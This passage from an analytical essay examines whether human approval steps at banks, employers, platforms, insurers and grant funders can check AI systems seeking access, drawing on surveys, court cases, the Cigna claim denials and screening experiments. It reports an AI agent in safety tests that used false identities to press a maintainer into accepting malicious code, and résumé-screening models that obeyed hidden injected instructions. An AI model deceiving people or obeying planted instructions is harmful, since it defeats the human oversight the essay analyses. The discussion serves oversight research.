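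In a survey by FT Longitude and the software companies SAS and Microsoft, 299 of 300 banking leaders said their banks used AI in credit and risk decisions, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). The gap between 54 percent and nearly 100 percent probably reflects differences in the questions and the firms surveyed more than any rapid change. CCAF's sample includes fintechs, payment companies and other firms that may not lend, and the SAS survey counted traditional predictive models as AI.

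SAS sells software for these decisions and has a reason to want banks to think they are behind. Its finding that 76 percent of banks expect autonomous credit and risk decisions at scale by 2031 is a prediction, and such predictions have failed before. Biometric Update's *AI agents may shift where consumers abandon bank onboarding* reports one example, which Leda Glyptis, a financial services adviser, described in a webinar. A large payments company had wrongly forecast that AI would do about a third of the work of onboarding customers and starting payments by the end of 2026.

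Regulators don't always require a person to approve each decision. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026) reports that 30 percent were using AI agents in their business and another 25 percent were running pilots. The regulator wants people to stay accountable and to have effective ways to monitor and intervene, but it said it would not require a person to sign off on every output or action. It said controls should match what an application is allowed to do and how much harm it could cause.

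CCAF found that some regulators have also begun to use AI to screen licence applications and to help with "fit and proper" checks. Australia's drafting guidance singled out these judgements as risky to automate. CCAF doesn't claim that software grants the licences.

### Employers

Figures for hiring are even harder to interpret, because "AI in HR" can mean anything from writing a job advertisement to ranking applicants. In CCAF's survey, 71 percent of the financial firms furthest along with AI used it in HR and workforce management, compared with 36 percent of the less advanced firms. Those percentages represent 87 and 64 firms, include pilots, and cover only the financial industry. They show that firms that already use a lot of AI tend to use it in managing staff too, but not how many applicants a machine turned down.

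Employers can reject job applicants automatically without AI. Many online application forms contain knockout questions, such as whether the applicant has a particular licence or the right to work in the country, and the wrong answer ends the application. The employer sets the rule once, and it may reject thousands of people before a recruiter opens any files. A newer tool might rank the remaining applications, and the recruiter may then read only the top 50. The tool hasn't formally rejected the person in 300th place, but that person has no more chance of an interview than someone who failed a knockout question.

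Derek Mobley, who is suing the software firm Workday in California, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. A recruiter probably wasn't reading applications at that hour, but the timing alone doesn't show whether a language model, a ranking tool or a simple knockout question was responsible. Workday denies that its software makes hiring decisions for its customers.

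Employers usually let software reject applicants but leave approval to people. Someone normally interviews the applicant before the employer makes an offer. An AI system applying for remote work under a false name might get past the software, but it would still face a person deciding whether to hire it.

### Platforms

Online platforms make far more decisions than banks or employers, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish some of those decisions. When a platform removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user its reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must also send those reasons to a public database. Each entry records whether software detected the problem and whether the decision was fully, partly or not at all automated.

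This database may be the largest public record of automated decisions anywhere, but companies fill in the entries themselves. In *The DSA's Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci examined 353 million entries from eight large social media platforms and found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent. The platforms also differed greatly in how they moderated and how much they automated, so an average over the whole database mostly describes the companies that file the most entries.

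The database also contains only restrictions, which is a more basic limit. Platforms file nothing when they let someone open an account or publish a post, so the automated share of entries measures only refusals, however high it is. Approvals on these platforms are probably even more automated, because posts and new accounts normally go live unless something stops them. There are too many for any company to have a person review each one first.

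Meta's product teams used to need approval from reviewers before changing Facebook or Instagram. The reviewers looked for risks to privacy, to children and to the public. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these risk assessments. A team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an instant decision, with a list of risks and conditions to meet before launch. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated issues.

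Meta says the software approves routine cases and refers exceptions to people. The documents NPR saw suggested a wider scope, since Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. The 90 percent figure was a plan, so it doesn't show how many reviews Meta went on to automate. But Meta did want software to take over approvals from people, including approvals of products that could affect billions of users.

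### Why some gates automate yes and others no

Online lenders and Meta's product reviews automate approvals more than refusals, as does any bank that opens an account whenever its checks find no problems. In hiring, by contrast, software removes applicants and people choose among the rest. Platforms also appear in published records to automate refusals more than approvals, but only because they don't have to report the accounts and posts they allow.

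Financial incentives explain much of the difference. A bank can take on every acceptable customer who applies, and it loses income when a good one goes elsewhere because of a long wait. If it makes a mistake, it can often close the account later. An employer with one job and 300 applicants must reject 299 of them, however good they are. It will rarely find out that it rejected someone excellent, while a bad hire can be expensive and unpleasant to undo. So it makes sense for the employer to have people choose whom to hire, and for the bank to have people review the doubtful cases.

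The law also gives American lenders a much stronger incentive to have employees review refusals than approvals. Lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and applicants can complain or sue if those reasons are bad. As with Europe's Article 22, successful applicants have little reason to object.

People can still refuse on a large scale when they want to. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) reports that in October 2026 JP Morgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside AI agents act inside customers' accounts. That is also a standing rule, and people made it specifically for AI. But the bank had to notice a kind of applicant it didn't want before it could write the rule. If the online shop's documents are valid and its scores are low, it looks like the kind of customer whose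 file nobody opens.

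## When an approval is a human check

The bank could have an employee approve every new account to make sure somebody opens the shop's file. How much this would help depends on what the employee can do with the file. A human check is a step where a person who understands the case can refuse it, and sometimes does. Many approvals that a person signs don't meet this definition.

### Five conditions

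An employee at an approval step works as a check if she sees the relevant facts, has time to weigh them, has the authority to refuse, faces some consequences for a wrong approval, and forms a judgment that the machine hasn't already determined. Any one of these conditions can be missing while the other four are met.

Suppose the reviewer has an hour for the shop's application, can refuse anyone, and must explain her decision if the account goes bad. The software gives her no score. But the application form still doesn't ask whether an AI system runs the business. She reads a set of valid documents carefully and approves the account without that information, which she couldn't have found in the file.

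If the bank adds the question, the answer may be on page 40 of a 60-page file that she has three minutes to read, which is too little time to find it.

An analyst lacks authority if she reads the whole file and decides that the account is a bad idea, but can only leave a comment for the sales team, which opens the account anyway. People can also have authority without knowing it. Ian Celantano, the tax officer in the Pintarich case, thought he lacked a power that the law gave him. A reviewer who wrongly believes she has to approve everyone with a low risk score will behave as she would if that were true.

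Suppose the reviewer works for an outside contractor. She has the facts, the time and the authority, and sees no advice from a machine. If she approves a fraudster, the bank takes the loss and she never hears about it, but every refusal brings a complaint that she has to answer. She may still do the job well out of conscience, so this condition probably matters less than the others. But over a few thousand files, she is likely to start approving people to avoid complaints.

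The hardest failure to see from outside occurs when the machine's recommendation determines the reviewer's view. The reviewer has everything she needs, but the screen shows "low risk, approve" in green above the documents, and she reads them looking for confirmation. Without the label she would have refused. She believes she made up her own mind, and anyone watching her read would believe it too. An observer can't tell from her record either, because a reviewer who approves 500 applications in a row may have stopped reading or may have had 500 honest applicants.

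### Doctors who signed in seconds

When the law requires a qualified person to decide, a company can sometimes technically comply with very little human review. Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported on internal records from the health insurer Cigna that it had reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for it, and picked out the mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

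Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One of them, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000. At the average speed, that would have taken her about 40 hours. If she had given each claim five minutes, it would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

One denial Dopke signed was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed that a patient named Nick van Terheyden lacked vitamin D. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though it would have been hard to document one without a test. An outside doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

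Dopke and her colleagues clearly met only one of the five conditions, the authority to refuse to sign. They saw no files and took almost no time, and the software had already determined the answer. Cigna also gave them a monthly scorecard showing how fast they cleared these cases, so they had more reason to hurry than to worry about mistakes.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes, and that no patient lost care because of it, since the reviews came after treatment. But Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases.

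Cigna's doctors were signing denials, while the permission argument depends on people who will refuse to sign approvals. But Cigna's reasons for skipping the review also apply to approvals. Under the older procedure, processing a denial could cost the company a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims was cheaper than examining them. As late as 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for one nerve test without looking at the patient's file. It added the test to its list after estimating that it could deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

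Cigna first approved and later refused claims without a human check, and in both cases a real review would have cost more than it seemed to be worth. A bank faces a similar calculation with a new account. Opening one costs little and most applicants are honest, so paying someone to read every file makes commercial sense only if the occasional bad customer is very expensive.

When a patient appeals, a person reads the file, but Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal a denial of this kind. In a different part of its business, the private Medicare plans it runs for older Americans, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure in advance, and ProPublica later reported that about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the refusals that nobody contested were probably wrong less often.

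### What advice does to people who read

Cigna's doctors never opened the files. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when reviewers do read before they decide, by asking people in the United States to screen résumés with and without advice from a simulated AI system. Hiring was a practical choice because most employers seem to rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In a 2024 survey by the company Resume Builder, which the paper cites, only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review.

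In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, which the researchers signalled through names and membership of student and cultural groups. Other people had already rated these four candidates' work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified because his experience was in a different occupation. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

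All participants did the first round without advice. In the next three rounds, in random order, the simulated AI recommended the two groups equally, with a moderate bias, or with a severe bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models had ranked résumés, and reversed it for some participants. In the severe rounds, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose both white candidates and only one of the others.

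| Simulated AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 49% | 41% |
| Recommends both groups equally | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the others | 25% | 23% |
| Recommends only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Recommends only the others | 9% | 14% |

The participants as a whole showed no significant preference when they had no advice or balanced advice. When the advice was moderately biased, they favoured each group about as often as the AI did. When it was severely biased, they followed it about 90 percent of the time for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, and only slightly less often for low-status jobs such as housekeeper.

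Distrusting the AI's advice only partly protected people from its bias. Participants who rated the advice as poor were still 44.6 percent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates for them. Those who called the advice unimportant shifted their choices by only 4 percent on average when a severe bias matched the usual American stereotype, with white candidates in high-status jobs and everyone else in low-status ones. Their choices shifted by 49.3 percent when an equally severe bias ran against that stereotype.

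These last results come from an exploratory analysis, so they are less certain than the main ones. Wilson and colleagues think people found the stereotypical bias more obvious. If that is right, reviewers are best at catching the mistakes they have learned to expect. Most bank employees have heard of stolen passports, but probably few have dealt with a company that has valid papers and is run by an AI system.

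The experiment doesn't show that people will approve anyone a machine recommends. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants who followed the advice never had to choose a worse one. In any single round, following the advice was a reasonable way to break a tie, and the bias would have become clear only over many rounds. Recommending the unqualified candidate would have better tested whether people can refuse, but the AI never did so. Participants were also paid a flat $8.65, and their choices had no consequences for them. They weren't selected for being recruiters, although previous hiring experience made no detectable difference to the results.

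Reviewers can apparently fail even without bad advice. Participants had four minutes to review five résumés, a realistic amount of time in recruitment, but in 345 of the 2,300 rounds, or 15 percent, they chose the unqualified candidate, who had the wrong work history. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds as failures of attention. They also excluded some rounds in which the AI had recommended candidates in the wrong proportions, which left 1,526 rounds from 528 people.

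### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Automation bias is people's tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. It can lead someone to act on bad advice despite evidence against it, or to fail to act on a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer who approves the online shop because none of the bank's checks flagged it may be making the second mistake.

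*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee software in government. Green concludes that these policies depend on oversight that most of the research suggests people can't do reliably. Training reduces automation bias, but neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the software's output eliminate it. Explanations of how the software reached its answer can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

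Part of the trouble is that institutions usually install software because they expect it to do better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Green points out that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

He also thinks that oversight rules can do harm by making people comfortable with software they would otherwise reject, and by shifting blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed sloppy investigators. The detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Holding reviewers accountable for wrong approvals can make them more attentive, but if the other four conditions aren't met, it mostly gives the institution someone to punish.

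But some evidence, including some in Green's own article, shows that people can refuse after a machine has said yes. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and keep the person in jail. Green counts this as a failure of oversight, because the judges detained too many people and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. He may well be right, but the judges were still able to refuse what the software had recommended. Judges have full authority and may expect public anger if someone they release commits a serious crime, so they have reasons to refuse that a bank clerk usually doesn't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who decided which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of their software's errors.

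People can also resist a persistent AI system. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* disclosed that an agent in the institute's tests had used false identities to press the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer rejected it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how a student had first tested the code and raised the alarm.

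Green's evidence predates today's language models, and much of it is about forecasts that nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. A bank's reviewer can sometimes phone the owner or search a company register, so she has a better chance of finding out that the software is wrong. But she needs a reason to check, and the software's output indicates that she has none.

### What European law asks for

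The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) applies from July 2027 to banks and many other firms, which it describes as gatekeepers of the EU's financial system. Paragraph 5 of *Article 76 Processing of personal data* allows these firms to use decisions from automated processes or AI systems only under certain conditions. The data must come from the customer checks that the regulation requires. The customer must be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it relates to a report of suspicious activity. Most importantly, any decision to take on, refuse or keep a customer must be "subject to meaningful human intervention", to make sure it is accurate and appropriate.

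The same applies when a firm decides whether to carry out a one-off transaction, or whether to tighten or relax its checks on a customer. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, which mainly helps people who complain, this rule expressly covers successful applications and applies even if nobody objects. It also refers to customers in general, so it seems to cover companies run by AI systems as well as people.

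The words "subject to" leave some room for argument. On a strict reading, a person must consider each decision before it takes effect. A bank might prefer a looser reading, in which software opens the account and an employee has the power to step in. The stated purpose supports the strict reading, because it is hard to see how someone could ensure that a decision is accurate without looking at the case. But a bank could answer that a well-tested system that people monitor is more accurate than tired employees reading files.

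The EU's AI Act instead regulates the software. Under Article 14, the makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and ignore, override or stop the system. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness.

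These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Systems already on the market by then may be exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers them only once their makers significantly change the design. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the amendment also clarified the scope of this grace period.

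The Act also excludes AI that detects financial fraud from the high-risk credit category. A bank's fraud tool can stop an applicant as surely as a bad credit score, yet the credit category would place no oversight duties on it. That category also covers the creditworthiness of people, not companies, so a loan to the shop's company would fall outside it. For such decisions, a European bank's main duty to involve a person will come from Article 76, which applies whatever kind of software the bank uses.

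### Whether one person can review thousands of files

Seven of the 41 documents that Green examined call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none of the seven defines it precisely. Together they suggest that a reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of relying on its answer. They don't specify any consequence for a wrong approval or, more seriously, how much time the reviewer should have.

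According to some guidance, including the UK data protection regulator's, a decision may count as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. That is a sensible warning against rubber-stamping, but the rate of agreement is a poor test of whether staff are checking the decisions. If nearly all of a bank's applicants are honest, a careful reviewer will agree with a good system nearly every time. Telling her to disagree more often won't help, since Green finds that people tend to override software in the wrong cases.

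Time is easier to measure. Suppose an employee at the bank that receives 50,000 applications a year can spend 1,500 hours a year reading files. If she reviews every application herself, she has 1.8 minutes for each. If the bank pays for 19 more reviewers, each person handles 2,500 files and has 36 minutes for each. A person can therefore give real attention to thousands of cases a year, but not to tens of thousands, whatever her training or authority.

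She may not stay alert even with 36 minutes for each file. If the bank should refuse one applicant in 1,000, each of the 20 reviewers will see only two or three such applicants a year. A reviewer who approved every file without reading it would be right 99.9 percent of the time. That makes it hard to stay suspicious, especially when the software has already marked the file as low risk.

Green mentions a promising remedy in which reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the software's recommendation. Studies have found that this can improve the decisions people and software make together. It addresses the problem in the résumé experiment, because the reviewer forms her own view before the software can influence it. But she must then do the whole job herself, so the bank saves much less time than it hoped. On the strict reading of Article 76, a bank in the EU also couldn't meet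 JP Morgan's one-minute target.

Banks will be tempted to compromise by having software prepare a one-page summary that an employee can read in a few minutes before she approves the account. Some tools on sale already gather the information and recommend an answer. The employee would have the authority to refuse and enough time to read the summary, but she would depend on the software for her facts. If it left out the line showing that an AI system was running the shop, she would have no reason to ask for the full file.

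## Whether machines or people are better at refusing

If the employee relies on the software's summary anyway, the bank might reasonably ask what she adds. Software can reject a bad applicant without her. It doesn't get tired towards the end of the day, and nobody can bribe it. People have approved some very bad applicants. A defender of automation can argue that if machines refuse the right applicants more reliably than people do, replacing the people should make it harder for a dangerous AI system to get what it needs.

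### Two kinds of error

A gatekeeper can admit an applicant it should have refused, or refuse one it should have admitted. A stricter threshold reduces wrongful admissions but increases wrongful refusals, unless the screening also improves.

Suppose 50 of the bank's 50,000 applicants are fraudsters. Fraudsters tend to get high risk scores, but a few score low, and some honest people score high. The bank accepts everyone below a certain score and refuses the rest. The figures in this table are invented.

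| Bank accepts scores below | Fraudsters wrongly admitted | Honest applicants wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 500 |
| 30 | 10 | 2,500 |
| 10 | 2 | 10,000 |

Lowering the limit from 30 to 10 keeps out eight more fraudsters and turns away 7,500 more honest people. If each fraudster costs the bank $20,000 and each lost customer costs it $100, its mistakes cost $450,000 at a limit of 30 and $1.04 million at a limit of 10, so the bank should keep the limit at 30. If each fraudster costs $200,000 instead, the totals are $2.25 million and $1.4 million, and the limit of 10 is better.

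Software can do this arithmetic, but someone has to decide how bad it is to accept a customer who should have been refused. A bank will count its own losses but has less reason to count the harm a customer does to everyone else.

### What people have let in

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money. The Justice Department put the total penalties at about $3 billion, including a record $1.3 billion from FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through the bank.

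The largest network belonged to a man whom staff knew as David. More than once, he deposited over $1 million in cash in a single day, and he gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. In another scheme, five employees helped a network that laundered about $39 million to Colombia and reused the same Venezuelan passports to open several accounts. The Treasury Department (2024) also described an employee who took bribes to open accounts for shell companies. A simple program that compared passport numbers could not have been bribed and could have caught the reused passports.

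But TD's software did badly too. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automatic monitoring between January 2018 and April 2024. It added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 until late 2022, even though it launched services such as Zelle, which lets people send each other money. Senior executives had insisted that the budget stay flat, so people were responsible for the software's failures as well as those at the counter.

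People have also hired workers who lied about who they were. In April 2026, a federal court in Boston sentenced two Americans, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, for helping North Korean IT workers pose as US residents. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the workers used at least 80 stolen identities to get work at more than 100 American companies. The Wangs kept the companies' laptops in their homes to make it look like the workers were in the country.

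They also set up front companies to make the workers look properly employed, Lyngaas (2026) reports for CNN in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, told Lyngaas that staffing agencies increasingly vouch for such workers without knowing who they are and claim to have checked their backgrounds. An employer that trusts the agency has little reason to check again.

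The workers collected salaries, but one scheme member also took export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor, and the Justice Department says that North Korean workers have held companies' data for ransom. The schemes have continued despite the arrests. In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 suspected laptop farms in 16 states, and in October 2026 it acted against schemes that had affected more than 70 American companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026).

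Employers normally interview people before hiring them, so many of these workers probably got past at least one person. This is evidence against relying on an interview to stop an AI system applying under a false name. However, nobody knows how many employers turned such workers away, and the stolen identities also had to get past any software the companies used. These cases show that human checks can fail badly, but not that automated checks would have done better.

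### Language models that say yes too easily

An independent test of fraud screening would be the best way to compare machines with people, but outsiders can rarely run one. A bank may never learn about the fraudsters it approved, and it seldom finds out whether the people it refused were honest. A vendor's claim to stop 95 percent of fraud therefore depends on how it counted the fraud it missed. Researchers can more easily check how language models judge résumés and research proposals, although this is only indirect evidence about banks.

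Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested whether four language models detected when an applicant lacked a job requirement. They took 14 job descriptions from India, including ones for a software engineer and an orthopaedic surgeon, and used another model to write a résumé for each that met all the requirements. They then made weaker versions that lacked one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions that added qualifications the employer would prefer. Each of the four models evaluated each of the 210 resulting résumés 20 times.

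When three required qualifications were missing and the models had to check each one against a list, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26 percent of the gaps, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the four, detected 87 percent. Removing the three qualifications lowered the average score MiniMax-M3 gave the résumé for the software engineer's job from 72 to 59.5 out of 100. But when asked for a plain decision, the model still shortlisted every version of that résumé every time.

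An employer could avoid this by asking for scores and setting its own cut-off, but models use the scale differently. The score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for two of the others. An employer with a cut-off of 60 could therefore unintentionally become much stricter or more lenient by switching models.

Grant applications show a similar problem. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The models gave higher scores than the expert reviewers and spread them over a narrower range. In one call for engineering and physical sciences, the reviewers averaged 4.34 out of 6, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Gemma 3 27B, the model whose scores agreed most closely with theirs, averaged 4.73, with a standard deviation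 of 0.31. If both sets of scores roughly follow a bell curve, refusing every application scored below 4 would eliminate about 35 percent using the reviewers' scores and about 1 percent using the model's.

A funder could correct for this by setting a higher cut-off for the model. A poor ranking would be harder to correct, but the model ranked applications only slightly worse than a single reviewer did. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between reviewers, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. It did much worse at matching the panels that choose the winners. Its correlation with panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 among the panellists. Thelwall and colleagues could give the models only two sections of each application and had to use fairly small models that would run in a secure environment,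 so a better-equipped system might do better.

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who receives emails from strangers. In a pilot, the strangers asked for a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or the professor's CV, and every model approved every request. The requests were meant to be realistic and may well have deserved approval, so the pilot didn't test whether the models could spot a bad one. But it suggests that a model left to answer such emails by default may refuse almost no one.

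### Names, order and hidden instructions

AlDahoul and colleagues then made the models choose between two applicants who differed only in their country, one from the Global North (roughly, the richer countries) and one from the Global South. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the Southern applicant 87 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 80 percent of the time and GPT-4o 75 percent. Two small models mostly chose the Northern applicant, with Llama 3.1 8B choosing the Southern one 30 percent of the time and Gemma 3n only 15 percent. The larger models' preference was mostly stronger for applicants from poorer countries.

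People aren't neutral either. The study followed an earlier experiment that emailed real academics to ask for paywalled articles. The academics shared articles less often when the sender's name was Nigerian or Pakistani than when it was German. Replacing the academics with a large model would probably remove that bias and introduce a different one. In hiring, Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect from surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes, although some individual scores differed sharply. A biased screening system can also do more damage than a biased recruiter if many employers use it.

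Some of the models' choices depended on the order of the applicants, which no recruiter would defend as a reason to choose someone. When Roy and colleagues showed the models two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time if it came first. In the professor experiment, Llama tended to choose whoever came first. A person may also tire or compare an applicant with the previous one, but an employer can at least discover the model's problem easily by reversing the order and running it again.

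Software can't be bribed with gift cards, but applicants can sometimes influence a language model through what they write to it. Roy and colleagues hid instructions in résumés, and three of the four models frequently obeyed them when there were no safeguards. Warning the models and marking the résumé text as outside material greatly reduced this for two of them, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying. The researchers also had an employee without the necessary authority ask for a requirement to be waived. The models agreed about 65 percent of the time when they had only the hiring rule, and about 1 percent of the time when the system also specified what users could change and marked their requests. When installed, this is a far better safeguard than TD had against its own tellers.

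### AI interviews with human decisions

The best evidence from real hiring comes from an experiment in which AI gathered the information and people made the decisions. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. All applicants also took a language and reasoning test. A human recruiter then reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

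The company received 70,884 applications. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, notes that the main results compare the 53,660 applicants whom the researchers assigned directly to a human or an AI. In the human group, 8.70 percent received an offer, compared with 9.73 percent in the AI group, a relative increase of 12 percent. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

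The AI seems to have helped recruiters avoid wrongful refusals without making noticeably more wrongful admissions. In the AI group, 18 percent more applicants started the job, and 17 percent more were still employed after a month. Both figures rose by more than the number of offers, but they should have risen by less if the extra offers had gone mainly to unsuitable people. In a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

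One likely reason is that the AI asked questions more consistently and covered more of the required topics. Recruiters scored the AI's interviews higher than their own but gave those scores less weight in their decisions, relying more on the language test. Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7 percent of the interviews had technical problems, but applicants reported about half as much gender discrimination from the AI as from recruiters. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended. According to Chicago Booth, he cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume jobs with structured interviews best.

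None of this tests whether the AI would have exposed an impostor. The AI did not refuse anyone, and it followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. A North Korean worker with a stolen identity could have answered the guide's questions well.

### Refusals that nobody planned

A machine that made fewer errors of both kinds would still not be a human check. The shop's application had a risk score of 12. If the bank lowered its limit to 10, the software would refuse the shop, along with 10,000 honest people, but not because an AI system runs the shop, which the score doesn't measure. If the owner switched to an older email address and the score fell to 8, she would get the account. An employee who found out about the AI could refuse the shop at any score.

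The dispute is partly about which bad applicants matter. A strict automated system may well be better than a person at refusing applicants who use stolen passports or other known tricks. But the permission argument also depends on someone refusing a kind of applicant that the institution hasn't seen before and has no rule for yet.

The TD Bank case provides some evidence that people notice things their software doesn't detect. One store manager emailed another about David, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." A different manager told his supervisors that the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. When an employee asked how buying more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in one day was not money laundering, a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is." Branch staff also flagged suspicious activity by some shell companies, but the bank filed no report until law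 enforcement contacted it, more than 13 months after the accounts were opened.

These employees felt the unease that people hope a human check will provide, but they had no power to act on it. The bank even told some branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. David also wasn't subtle. An ordinary rule about large cash deposits would have caught him if the bank had wanted it to, so the case doesn't show that tellers could detect something truly new.

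There is also evidence against giving people more discretion. Roy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that linked shorter employee tenure to managers overriding a hiring test's recommendations. The managers presumably thought they had noticed something the test missed. The academics who ignored emails from people with Nigerian names were also using their discretion. People acting on a hunch can refuse where a score wouldn't, but some of those refusals will result from prejudice or error.

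Thelwall and colleagues argue that human experts may be more open to proposals on an emerging problem, such as a new virus, and may think about the wider health of their field. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, and the argument concerns approving unusual applicants rather than refusing them.

Language models complicate the distinction because they can respond to things that no one put on a list. AlDahoul and colleagues told Claude to choose one of two applicants, but in 3.3 percent of its responses it chose neither, typically explaining that choosing by nationality alone would be discrimination. A person who did that would seem to be refusing out of conscience. But Claude declined 5.7 percent of the time when the Northern applicant came first and only 1.0 percent when the Southern applicant did, although the choice was equally unfair in both cases. A bank couldn't rely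 on refusals like these, but they do suggest that future screening systems might refuse some applicants for reasons their owners hadn't thought of.

Using people and software together may work better than choosing between them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes experiments by Takano in which instructions to the model reduced some kinds of unsupported claims in résumés and human checkpoints reduced others, although some subtle errors remained after both. Institutions can also keep human judgement independent. In one experiment in *Better Together* (2025), only some recruiters saw a report from an AI interview, and the hiring managers who interviewed the shortlisted candidates didn't know which group of recruiters had picked them.

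The Spanish foundation la Caixa uses language models to identify grant proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly review those proposals in case the models are wrong. This protects applicants against wrongful refusals, and it is affordable because people read only the proposals that the models flag for rejection. A bank that wanted the same protection against wrongful approvals would have to pay people to read the files that its software marks for approval, which make up most of the total.

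## What happens when AI applies and AI decides

Applicants can use AI as well. The shop's owner might have a chatbot write the business plan that the bank asks for. Or she might leave everything to an applicant agent, an AI system that prepares or submits an application, or bargains over access, for a person, a firm or itself. When the bank also uses AI, the phrase "two AI systems negotiating access" can describe anything from a well-written form to a long argument over credit limits.

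### What "negotiating access" can mean

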